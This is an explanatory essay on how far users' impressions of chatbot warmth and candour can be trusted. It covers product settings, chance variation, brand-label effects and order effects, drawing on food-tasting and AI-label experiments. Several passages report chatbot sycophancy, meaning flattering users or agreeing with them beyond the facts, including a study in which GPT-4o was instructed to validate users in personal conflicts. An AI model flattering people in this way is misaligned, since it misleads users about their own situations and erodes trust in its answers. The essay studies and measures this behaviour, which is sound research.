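# How Reliable Are Users' Impressions of Differences in AI Models' Personality and Candour?

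## What users are judging when they compare two AI models

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on one or more large language models, which developers train first to continue text and then to answer people usefully. A billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

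Many users describe chatbots much as they describe acquaintances. They say that one is warm and another cold, that one flatters, that one gives bad news straight, or that one hasn't been itself since the last update. Users can feel strongly about these differences. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company promised within days to bring back one of the older models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A person who calls one model warmer than another may well be right, but they are comparing two experiences that differed partly for reasons other than the models.

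### The model and the product around it

From here on, "model" means one fixed version of a trained AI system. Most people use models only through a product, such as the ChatGPT app, which adds its own instructions, a memory of the user, automatic routing between models, and formatting. The instructions are usually a system prompt, which is text that the company places before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see.

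Product settings can change a chatbot's manner without any change to the model. In January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the update as "Personality System Prompt Update", which suggests that the company rewrote the model's instructions and not the model itself. Each ChatGPT account also keeps its own memory and preferences, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, so two colleagues who type the same question may be giving the model quite different information along with it.

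Routing is harder to notice. From March 2026, paying customers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that was not listed in the model menu. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, conversations begun with it continued on a newer model. OpenAI also adjusts how long its models work on a question before answering. In January 2026 it shortened that time for some settings and, by accident, for the "Extended" setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking. For more than three weeks, until OpenAI fixed the mistake on 4 February, people who had chosen "Extended" got less thinking time than before under the same label.

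The same product or model name can also cover different systems. The GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released for everyday chat in August 2026 differed from the GPT-5.6 Sol in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming, and people on the free plan got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. New features also reach people at different times. *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI made ChatGPT's replies more personal in May 2026, subscribers to two paid plans got the stronger personalisation first, and only on the web. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and confusing summaries, and that an OpenAI employee replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed.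 If he was right, those professional reviewers were judging a version that the public never used.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour differs between its ordinary chat website and its API (application programming interface), which software developers use to reach the model without most of the consumer product around it. The researchers sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They used nine sets of questions, five times each, with memory switched off and a fresh chat for every question. Answers through the API were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also slightly more consistent, with two attempts at the same question 2.1 points more likely to be both right or both wrong. For ChatGPT, the performance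 gap between the two routes was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

Those are averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and sycophancy, so they are weak evidence about warmth. Companies don't generally disclose which exact version produced a reply, so the researchers had to match each website to the nearest API model they could identify, and part of the gap may come from mismatched versions. Still, the researchers could not reliably close the gap by adding publicly circulated system prompts or varying the other available controls. They had also switched off memory, so their figures leave out some differences between ordinary users.

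The gap between the API and the chat product can be much wider for behaviour closer to character. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in conversations that can feed a user's delusions, compares the two. The average intensity of ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviours was nearly twice as high through the API as in the chat product, and the chat product referred users to help 40 times as often. The twofold gap is probably the more stable figure, because a ratio of 40 can arise when one of the rates is close to zero. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and the chat product did somewhat worse, so the effect of the product settings on one model did not predict their effect on the other.

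Two users can get different replies to the same prompt, even with identical settings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks among the likelier ones, partly at random. Each pick affects the ones after it, so the reply a user sees is one of many possible replies. Two people who disagree about the same model may therefore both be describing accurately what they saw.

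### Personality and candour are tendencies

A single reply depends partly on chance, so calling a model "warm" or "honest" only makes sense as a claim about many replies. Personality here means a model's stable tendencies in manner across many prompts, such as how warm or formal it is and how often it jokes. The term doesn't imply an inner life. Suppose one model gives unearned praise in 30 of every 100 replies to a certain kind of request and another does so in 50. The second has the stronger tendency to flatter, but a user who sees one reply from each has a 15% chance of getting praise only from the first, and may then conclude that the first flatters more.

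Candour is the readiness to say what the model's evidence supports, including unwelcome facts, doubts and its own errors. The most common failure of candour is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant. Candour and sycophancy are also rates, so they have to be measured over many answers. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues used posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They paired each post with a rewritten version that reversed the moral situation, and counted a model as sycophantic on that pair if it took the writer's side in both versions. They calculated the score from 100 such pairs, because siding with the writer is sometimes correct and a single answer therefore can't show sycophancy.

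Bluntness is a matter of tone, but users can easily mistake it for candour. Someone might show a chatbot a business plan with an arithmetic error that turns a loss into a profit. A reply that praises the idea, sympathises with the work involved and then points out the error is both gentle and candid. "Stop dithering and launch it" is blunt, but it leaves out the error, which the person needed to know about. Product menus add to the confusion. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2025, it offered "Candid" as a preset beside "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional" and "Quirky", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). Someone who picks "Candid" may get a brisker manner without necessarily being told more unwelcome facts.

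A model's style and candour can also change together. OpenAI said its August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave shorter, less heavily formatted answers and offered a correction when simply agreeing would not help. In the company's internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts, replies with at least one factual error were 68 per cent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. A user who found the new version more honest could have been responding to its corrections or its brevity, and would have had trouble telling which.

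### Repeatable impressions and correct ones

An impression is reliable if the same person would form it again from new replies under the same conditions, or if other people would form it independently. It is valid if it matches what the model does across the range of prompts the claim covers. An impression that reverses from one day to the next can't reflect a steady trait, so some reliability is necessary for validity, though far from sufficient.

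Users can correctly notice a change in a model's behaviour and still misjudge what it means. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes complaints from late 2026, after the release of GPT-6.2. One user reported that ChatGPT had not addressed them by name in six separate conversations, although it knew the name, and others posted similar complaints. The observation about names was repeatable and correct. If the user had concluded that the new model no longer remembered who they were, a seventh conversation and the complaints from strangers on Reddit would have seemed to confirm it, but the conclusion would have been wrong. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI explained that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had overcorrected. Concluding that the model had become colder would have been a similar leap. In one case, the chatbot avoided a user's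 preferred nickname but offered generic pet names instead, which is odd behaviour but hardly a sign of coldness.

Validity also depends on whether the claim is about the product or the model. "ChatGPT stopped using my name" was true of the product on that person's account, but six conversations through the app could not show whether it was true of the model with other instructions. Many arguments about whether a model "really" changed are between people who mean the product and people who mean the model.

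### What goes into a reported difference

A user who says that model A is warmer than model B is acting as a rater, a person who judges replies. At least seven things may have influenced the judgement.

| Influence | What it contributes | What the user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The models' behaviour | The real difference in tendencies, as the product settings have shaped it | The replies that happened to arrive |
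| The prompts | Different questions, or different wording, put to each model | The user's own words, but usually not the system prompt |
| Chance variation | Which of many possible replies came up | Nothing from one reply; something from sending the prompt again |
| The name | What the user expects of the brand | The name, but not how far it sways the judgement |
| The order | The effect of reading one reply before the other | The order, but again not its effect |
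| The rater's standard | How warm a reply must be to count as warm, which may shift over time | Very little, since few people keep a record of last year's standard |
| The rater's taste | What this person happens to like | A good deal, though a liking is easy to take for a fact about the model |

Differences in taste explain some complaints that seem contradictory. Keverenge notes that some people objected to ChatGPT using their names at the start of nearly every reply, and two months later others objected that it never used them. Both groups may have described its behaviour accurately.

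A user can reduce a few of these influences by giving both models the same prompt, sending it several times, and reading the replies in the opposite order the next day. These steps don't remove the influence of the model's name, because anyone who opens two apps knows which is which and can't tell by introspection how the same reply would have seemed under the other logo.

### How people ordinarily compare

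Few comparisons take even those precautions. Many users rely on what *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) calls "vibe-testing", trying their own prompts and judging the replies by their own criteria. Journalists do a more deliberate version. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a writer tested the complaint that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever and reached a different conclusion from the users who were complaining. This doesn't refute them, because the writer used different prompts and a different account, and ran only five tests.

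Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 active chatbot users in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Respondents said which of seven platforms they had used in the past six months. For each one, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and reported why they had adopted it and how well it served six kinds of task. The figures for individual platforms come from a second wave of 237 people. Among those who gave full details, about four in five used a chatbot daily and more than a quarter were software developers.

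The top three models had nearly equal average ratings. Claude averaged 3.80, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, both averaged 3.78. Gemini followed at 3.51, then Grok at 3.50, Mistral at 3.32 and Llama at 2.95. Only 45 people rated Claude, so its true average among such users could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. The five-point scale is also coarse, and Awan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made real differences look smaller.

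Ratings of ChatGPT depended heavily on who was rating it. The 100 people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had tried another chatbot first gave it 2.82. This gap of 1.34 points is larger than the 0.85 points between the highest- and lowest-rated platforms in the survey. The researchers read it as a sign of anchoring, in which the first tool sets expectations for later ones. Selection could equally explain it, since first-time users who disliked ChatGPT may have left and dropped out of the sample, and people who came from other chatbots may use it for odd jobs that suit it less. The survey data can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned respondents to a first chatbot.

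The comparisons between platforms have the same problem. Every respondent knew the brand, so each rating combines their expectations with the model's behaviour. Respondents had also chosen their own chatbots, for different reasons. The top reason was the look and ease of the interface for ChatGPT and word of mouth for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek users had often heard it praised before trying it. Respondents also used their own prompts, and developers ask different questions from students. Developers rated Claude above ChatGPT, 4.07 to 3.73, but only 14 of them rated Claude. Respondents also differed in what they could compare a chatbot with. Claude users who used more platforms tended to be less satisfied with Claude, perhaps because they had more to compare it with, or perhaps because dissatisfied people try more platforms.

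The survey offers very little on personality and candour, since none of its rating questions covered warmth or honesty. The closest was a free-text question about frustrations, which received 170 answers. Thirty-eight concerned made-up facts, 26 concerned refusals or filtering, and five concerned sycophancy. Awan and colleagues report that the five sycophancy complaints were about Claude. These are no evidence that Claude flattered its users more than the other six chatbots did, because there were only five, the respondents knew which chatbot they were criticising, and the sorting of answers by theme was not independently checked.

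## How brand names and expectations change reported experience

Awan and colleagues' survey could not separate the effect of a chatbot's name from the effect of its behaviour. To measure the name's effect, or label effect, a researcher has to change only the name and see how much people's judgements change.

Most of the evidence about brands comes from food researchers, who have run experiments like this since at least the 1960s, partly because it is easy to serve the same beer with and without its label. Tasting beer differs from reading advice, not least because advice can be reread, but in both cases people have to give a rating when no rating is obviously right.

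### How an expectation moves a rating

A familiar name creates an expectation, and people's ratings often move towards it, which psychologists call assimilation. Someone who has heard that a chatbot is warm may notice the one friendly phrase in a plain, polite reply and rate the whole reply as warm. Ratings can also move away from the expectation, an effect called contrast. A reader who expected much more warmth might find the same reply disappointing and rate it as colder than they would have without a name on it.

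Expectations can either raise or lower people's ratings of software. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed people positive, neutral or negative ratings of a video game before they played it. Positive ratings raised the players' own ratings if the game lived up to them. If it didn't, players marked it down for falling short, and this effect was even stronger. A chatbot's good reputation can therefore lower its ratings as well as raise them.

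Food scientists measure the pull of an expectation by collecting three ratings of the same product. People taste it without any information, which gives the blind rating, B. They read the label or description without tasting and say how much they expect to like the product, which gives E. They also taste it with the information in front of them, which gives R, for "real". The label's effect, as a share of the gap between the blind rating and the expectation, is then

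(R − B) / (E − B)

A ratio of 0 means the label made no difference, and 1 means the rating moved all the way to the expectation. A negative ratio indicates contrast. Suppose a reader rates an anonymous reply 50 out of 100 for warmth, expects 70 from the model's name alone, and rates the same reply 60 when the name is attached. The ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. If the reader rates the named reply 45 instead, the ratio is −5/20, or −0.25.

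Proserpio, Fia and colleagues (2020), in *Winemaking Byproducts as Source of Antioxidant Components*, used the three ratings to test beetroot purée. They prepared four versions with increasing amounts of a sour, astringent extract from unripe grapes, which is rich in plant compounds called phenols. The tasters, 101 students and staff at the University of Milan, rated their liking from 0 to 100. The information was a short text saying that extracts from winemaking waste could make food production more sustainable and might benefit health.

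| Purée | Blind (B) | Expected (E) | Real (R) | (R − B) / (E − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extract | 51.2 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 0.20 |
| Low dose | 53.6 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 0.10 |
| Medium dose | 49.7 | 56.2 | 52.3 | 0.40 |
| High dose | 48.9 | 55.4 | 49.9 | 0.15 |
| Average | 50.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 0.22 |

On average the text raised expectations by 5.9 points and actual liking by 1.3, a little over a fifth as much. The rise in liking may be due to chance, since B and R did not differ significantly. The ratios for single purées are even less reliable, because each divides a small, noisy difference by another fairly small one. For the low dose, E and B were so close that the ratio means very little.

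For three of the purées, Proserpio and colleagues also plotted each taster's change in rating (R − B) against the gap between that person's expectation and blind rating (E − B). The slopes were between 0.65 and 0.84, much higher than 0.22, but they may overstate assimilation because the blind rating appears in both quantities. Someone who gave an unusually low blind rating, perhaps because they were in a bad mood that day, will tend to have a large E − B and a large R − B whatever effect the text had.

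This artefact can be large. Suppose that the three ratings are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, v. Because the two differences share only B, their covariance is v, while the variance of E − B is 2v. The slope is the covariance divided by this variance, or 0.5, even though expectations had no effect on the ratings. The slopes in the beetroot study are therefore much weaker evidence of assimilation than they appear, and the averages are more reliable. A chatbot study could reduce the problem by collecting two separate blind ratings from each person and using a different one in each difference.

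### Beer, cola and milk

The Milan tasters read a text about an ingredient they had probably never thought about. A well-known brand comes with years of advertising and habit, so its influence could be much stronger than the text's.

The classic test is Allison and Uhl's, from 1964. According to Money magazine, they sent a few hundred volunteers five popular lagers that experts considered noticeably different in taste. People rated their preferred brands higher when the beers were labelled, but "showed virtually no preferences for certain beers over others" when they weren't. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people perceived between the brands came mainly from marketing. In a later experiment, *Probably not the best lager in the world*, young drinkers tasted three lagers blind and then again with the bottles present. They seemed unable to pick out their favourite in the blind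 round, and seeing the brands changed their evaluations.

Fifteen years after the first study, Uhl and Mauser argued in *Allison and Uhl Revisited* (1979) that the original test had covered too narrow a range of beers and used too crude a measure, because people rated each beer separately instead of comparing them directly. In the new experiment, 240 students tasted beers from nine brands sold in British Columbia. Each student tasted three labelled pairs and three unlabelled pairs, believing that the unlabelled beers were possible new products. For every pair, they chose the beer they preferred and said which had more of each of eight qualities.

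This time the names had no significant effect on preference or on judgements of bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness. They did affect which beer the students judged to be stronger, lighter, heavier-bodied and more filling. The students found Olympia, an American beer, lighter with its label than without it, which fits the common belief in Canada that American beers are light.

A brand name can therefore change how people describe a product without changing how much they like it. The same could happen with chatbots. People might rate a model as warmer because its name has a reputation for warmth, yet not prefer its replies more often. A study that measured only preferences would miss this effect.

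Steady preferences don't show that drinkers can tell beers apart by taste, although Uhl and Mauser read their results that way. People who can't taste any difference and choose at random will also show the same pattern with and without labels, as long as they ignore the labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the labelled round came first or second. Everyone apparently did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have added to the label effect or hidden part of it.

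Averages can also stay steady when many people change their minds. Laureanti, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of physiological and non-contact signals to evaluate the emotional component*, gave 25 young people Coca-Cola and another cola, first in unmarked glasses and then with the names visible. One person had no preference in either round. Of the other 24, 16 preferred Coca-Cola in the blind round and 17 when they could see the names. But 11 of them switched between rounds, six to Coca-Cola and five away from it.

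The experiment can't show how many of the 11 switches the brand caused. About ten people would have switched even if everyone's second choice had been unrelated to their first, and the experiment had no second blind round to show how often these people contradicted themselves when nothing had changed. Counting how many people change their minds after learning the names of two chatbots has the same problem. Better evidence that the brand affects ratings of Coca-Cola comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *strange brew*, which reports that people rate the drink higher when the cup carries the brand.

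Names seem to matter less when the products themselves are very different. In *Comparison of volatile aroma compounds and consumer perception*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) had 114 people in South Korea taste four Korean milks and three from Germany, Poland and Australia. They tasted the milks blind one day and with the cartons and prices visible the next. Overall liking changed significantly for only one milk, a Korean one, which rose from 6.87 to 7.25 on a nine-point scale. The Korean milks were rated higher than the imported ones on both days, and Park and colleagues concluded that packaging and price had limited effects.

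That is a fair summary of the ranking, but seeing the cartons may have affected ratings more than these tests of one milk at a time suggest. Average liking for taste and flavour rose for every Korean milk and fell for every imported one. The gap between the two groups was about 1.9 points in the blind test and 2.5 points with the cartons in view, so about a quarter of the gap on the second day had not been there on the first. The blind test always came first, so some of the increase could have come from people giving more extreme scores after a day's practice. Price also complicates the comparison, because the imported milks were mostly cheaper, which might have made people more forgiving.

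If chatbots are like milk in this respect, users could be right about which of two models is warmer and still overestimate the difference. Most of the tasters bought only Korean milk and had never drunk imported milk, so their loyalty and their familiarity with the taste both favoured Korean milk. Long-time users of one chatbot may be in a similar position, because they are used to its manner as well as its name.

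### Whether the name changes the experience or only the report

Someone who rates Coca-Cola higher in a branded cup may enjoy it more, or may enjoy it just as much as before and give the answer that seems appropriate for a famous brand. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) tried to separate these possibilities by serving beer with a little balsamic vinegar in it and varying when people learned about this off-putting ingredient. One group judged the beer without hearing about the vinegar, another heard about it before tasting, and a third heard about it after tasting but before judging.

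The Association for Psychological Science recounts that, in each experiment, the only significant difference was between people who knew about the vinegar before tasting the beer and everyone else. People told afterwards did not differ significantly from those who were never told. This suggests that the expectation changed how the beer tasted. If it had changed only what people reported, it should have affected both groups who were told, since both knew about the vinegar when they gave their opinion. However, people told afterwards may have already made up their minds and been reluctant to change them, so the news may have had little effect on their reports.

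Timing also mattered in a larger study. In *A taste of things to come*, Banovic, Arvola and colleagues (2022) gave 643 people in Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Romania pasta, bread and biscuits enriched with oat protein. Some read about the protein content before their first taste, some read about it afterwards, and a control group received no information. Ratings of taste fell once people had tried the products, but they fell less among people who had read the information beforehand. After tasting, people who had the information thought the products were healthier than they had thought before, while people without it thought they were less healthy.

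Something similar could easily happen with a blunt reply from a chatbot. A reader who has heard that the model is honest might take the bluntness as candour, while one who has heard that it is cold might take it as coldness. Both might read the reply carefully and be sure that their impression came from the text.

Other evidence also suggests that labels affect more than how politely people answer. The lager experiment gave drinkers a reason to state their valuations honestly, and the brands still affected those valuations, though a drinker can honestly value a brand for reasons other than taste. Laureanti and colleagues recorded skin conductance, which rises when people are emotionally aroused. The response to the lesser-known cola was higher when people could see its name, while the response to Coca-Cola did not change significantly. Skin conductance is harder to fake than a rating, but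 it measures arousal rather than enjoyment, and this was one of well over a hundred comparisons in data from 25 people.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for comparing models. A name may make a reply feel warmer, and the reader may really enjoy that warmth, but it didn't come from the model's choice of words. It matters more in practice when readers learn the name. The vinegar experiments suggest that a name affects an impression less when people learn it after reading than before, and people who open a chatbot app have nearly always seen the name before they read the first reply.

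### Sham assistants and "AI" labels

Of the experiments so far, only those with beer, cola and milk tested brands, and the milk cartons also showed the price and country of origin. The beetroot and oat studies tested information about ingredients. In some of the AI experiments below, researchers told people that an AI was helping them when it wasn't. In others, they presented the same text as written by a human or an AI, or warned users that a chatbot might flatter them. None of the AI experiments put one chatbot's name on a rival's reply, so none directly measures the effect of a chatbot brand.

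Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles with a fictitious AI that supposedly read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to suit them. In the second of two experiments, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the sham assistant and 40 without it, and half started with the assistant. The 75 people in the final analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2 per cent with it and 60.8 per cent without it, but still gave it the better rating afterwards.

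In the first experiment, each of the 255 people in the analysis had only one kind of support, or none. The webcam assistant did not significantly raise their expectations or their ratings afterwards, but a simpler sham, which supposedly made the puzzles easier after mistakes, raised both. People who rated their own performance higher had generally solved more puzzles, but the sham raised ratings without a matching improvement in performance. Kosch and colleagues could show this because puzzles have correct answers. A similar effect on ratings of a model's warmth would be harder to detect, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

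Expectations about AI can also survive a direct attempt to change them. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) gave people a letter-recognition task, again with a sham AI that was supposedly on for half the time. They told one group that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the other that it was unreliable, worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups thought they did better with it, and the description made no clear difference to their estimates. Averaged over guesses made before and after the task, the 64 people in the analysis put their scores at about 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off.

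Participants did slightly better when they believed the AI was on, answering 7 milliseconds faster and getting 90.1 per cent right, compared with 89.4 per cent otherwise. The improvement they reported was equivalent to about six percentage points, nearly nine times the real gain in accuracy. Only 27 of the 64 said at the end that they had fully believed in the AI, so the study may not have been a fair test of the descriptions' effect.

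In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues used only the negative description and made half of the participants pass a test on it before continuing. The tested half no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, although they still expected to do slightly better overall. Inattention therefore probably explains part of the original result. Researchers who ask raters to ignore a chatbot's name will probably have similar trouble, because some raters won't take in the instruction and others may be unable to follow it.

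### Who wrote the advice

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question of warmth, reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice written by people and 50 written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They told raters either that the advice came from a human or that it came from an AI, regardless of who had written it, so they could estimate the effect of the real author separately from the effect of the label.

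They reported these effects as d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In the second of their two experiments, which analysed 500 people's ratings, the perceived quality of the advice was 0.53 higher when GPT-4 had actually written it and 0.26 lower when it was labelled as AI. These effects come to 0.59 and 0.31 points on the five-point rating scale. The label's effect was about half as large as the text's, but it was not trivial.

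For emotional empathy, however, meaning whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions or been through something similar, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.21, while the real author made no significant difference. On two other questions, about whether the author seemed to recognise the person's feelings and seemed motivated to engage with them, the real author affected the ratings and the label had no significant effect. One explanation is that readers can judge understanding from the words but can't tell from them whether the author has ever felt anything, so they rely more on what they believe about the author. Some of what people call warmth in a chatbot may be the impression that it has felt something. If so, a name will sway warmth ratings more easily than ratings of how useful the advice is.

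In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, which analysed 641 people, the labels had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. The differences were in the same direction, though, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.13 for quality under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. The labels were easy to miss. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what they had read about authorship. For the second experiment, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Users of a chatbot app see its name and logo all the time, so the second experiment is probably the better guide to everyday use.

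Festor and colleagues chose the advice that earlier readers found most human, so a human label was believable on text by GPT-4. The same label on an obviously robotic reply might have had less effect, or readers might have doubted it. Several earlier experiments that the researchers review found more clearly that people respond worse to text labelled as AI. In one, people who described a painful experience felt more heard by a chatbot's reply if they believed a person had written it.

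Labels can also affect people who couldn't have identified the source. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed participants answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by an AI. Participants guessed the source correctly 50 to 53 per cent of the time, about chance level, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Yet they trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. Medical experts also rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source, so expertise does not seem to protect against label effects.

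### Warnings about flattery

A warning that a chatbot flatters its users works rather like a bad reputation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI. A third saw that statement and a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do.

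The plain AI statement had no detectable effect. The warnings slightly lowered the ratings closest to candour, which were trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity (the largest effect was d = 0.18). They did not significantly change the ratings closest to warmth, which were how understood, validated and cared for people felt. All participants used the same sycophantic model, so the experiment can't compare the effect of the warnings with that of a real difference in sycophancy.

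The warning did not reliably change the chatbot's influence on its users either. People who saw a warning were about as convinced as those who did not that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, though the study could not exclude small effects. A user might say they know the chatbot flatters them and still come away more sure of themselves than they should be.

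These warnings were also true, so people who became more suspicious of the chatbot's objectivity had a more accurate view of it. A label effect therefore isn't always a mistake, and the same applies to brands. Someone who has seen good evidence that a company's models flatter people can reasonably use that evidence when deciding which chatbot to trust, especially if they have read only a few replies themselves. But their rating then partly repeats the evidence. If a thousand people read the same article about a model and then rate it with its name showing, their ratings are much weaker confirmation of the article than they appear to be.

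It is harder to say how much the names of rival chatbots affect ratings. ChatGPT and Claude are both AI, so swapping their names changes less than swapping "AI" for "human". But people who have used one of them daily for a year probably have stronger expectations than a line of text in an experiment can create. The effect would not have to be large to matter. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude's average satisfaction rating was 0.29 points above Gemini's on a five-point scale. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.31 points, also on a five-point scale. Satisfaction and quality are different measures, but a brand effect of about that size would be enough to produce the whole gap between the two chatbots.

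## How the order of presentation changes a comparison

Even when brand names are hidden, people may judge two replies differently depending on which one they see first or which side of the screen each is on. This is called an order effect, and it can make a comparison unfair. It matters most after an update, when nearly everyone who compares the new model with its predecessor has used the old one first. Any order effect will then push most of their opinions in the same direction, so collecting more opinions won't cancel it out.

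### Position, carry-over and fatigue

Suppose someone asks the old model for help with a difficult email and then asks the new one for the same help. The order can affect their opinion of the new model in at least three ways, even if both replies are equally good.

A position effect comes from where a reply appears in the sequence, whichever model wrote it. Someone who reads the old model's reply first may stay with it unless the new one is clearly better, or may favour the new reply because they remember it better.

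Carry-over depends on what the earlier reply was like. A polite reply can seem cold after one full of praise, and friendly after a curt one. The second model may also seem less insightful because the person has already read most of its advice in the first reply. These effects needn't be equally strong in both orders. Reading a gushing reply first might make a plain one seem cold, even if reading the plain one first barely changes how the gushing one seems. The effects also don't always appear. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that meeting a strong model in one blind comparison did not make people's next vote harsher.

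Raters tire as they read more. This hardly matters for two short emails, but a rater on their twentieth long reply may skim past the one sentence of doubt that made it candid. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) describes an experiment by Kamen and colleagues in which people rated four to 12 food samples and gave lower ratings in the second half of the session, though fullness may explain some of the drop.

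With only two replies, these influences are hard to tell apart, because people read the second reply both after seeing another and when they are more tired. Researchers can still measure the combined effect.

### A favourite among identical wines

Researchers can isolate the effect of order by serving the same thing more than once. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people that they would taste different local wines made from one grape variety. Each person actually got two, three, four or five glasses of the same wine. They had about 25 seconds for each glass and ten seconds between glasses, then named their favourite.

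Among the 32 people who got two glasses, about 70 per cent preferred the first. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20, so this result is not conclusive by itself. But in the longer sequences, people also chose the first glass more often than the second or third. In sets of four and five, people who knew more about wine also tended to favour the last glass.

Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that people compare each new wine with their current favourite and keep the favourite about 70 per cent of the time. With four wines, the first must win three comparisons, so its chance of being chosen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. The second has a 15 per cent chance, the third 21 per cent and the last 30 per cent. Sticking with the favourite can therefore help both the first and last wines. With five wines, the model puts the last (30 per cent) ahead of the first (24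 per cent), so the researchers added the assumption that later favourites are harder to beat. The revised model fits the data almost perfectly, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they adjusted the model to the same data.

Professional judges can also favour the first item. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that judges in the blind "technical challenge" on *The Great British Bake Off*, a televised baking contest, favoured the first dish they tasted. By contrast, *In the real world people prefer their last whisky* analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies each and found that the last whisky got the highest ratings and was most often the favourite, even after the researchers allowed for its age and alcohol content. But this was not an experiment, and the organisers may have saved the whisky they liked best until the end.

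### When the products really differ

Most people comparing chatbots see replies that differ, as the products did in Hunt's data, where 8,000 American shoppers each tried two of ten chewing gums. They chewed the first for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited six minutes and chewed the second. Each gum came first equally often, so if order had made no difference, half the shoppers would have preferred the first gum they tried. Even with the break between gums, 60.8 per cent did.

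The order effect was larger when the shoppers didn't know the brands. The first gum won 63.4 per cent of the time without its wrapper and 58.2 per cent with it. Hunt had predicted this, reasoning that people rely more on order when they have less information about the products. Researchers who hide chatbots' names could likewise remove the label effect but increase the order effect.

The order effect also depended on the question. The first gum did best on aroma, where 64.1 per cent of those who expressed a preference chose it, but only 53.8 per cent found it sweeter. When asked which gum stuck more to their teeth, people chose the second more often, although nearly half had no preference. The shoppers may simply have liked the first gum more and so credited it with more good qualities and fewer bad ones. If chatbot users do the same, they could be more likely to call the first reply "warmer"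 or "more helpful", and less likely to call it "more annoying".

Other product tests suggest that order matters more when the products are hard to tell apart. Hunt describes a 1956 experiment by Mitchell that used pairs of whiskey samples ranging from identical to very different. People clearly favoured the first sample when the two were identical, but the bias was not significant for the most different pair. In 1969, Day found no order bias in 15 tests of food products. He suspected that his products were too different to show it, so he ran two more tests with 85 people each. He found no order effect for an obviously different pair, and a tendency towards order bias for an identical pair that could have been due to chance. This is weak support for Day's explanation, but together with Mitchell's result it suggests that order may matter most when a company has changed a model only slightly.

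Mitchell also found that the bias disappeared when people tried another whiskey before the test pair. The advantage may therefore come from being first in the session. If so, chatbot researchers could reduce it by showing users a practice reply first.

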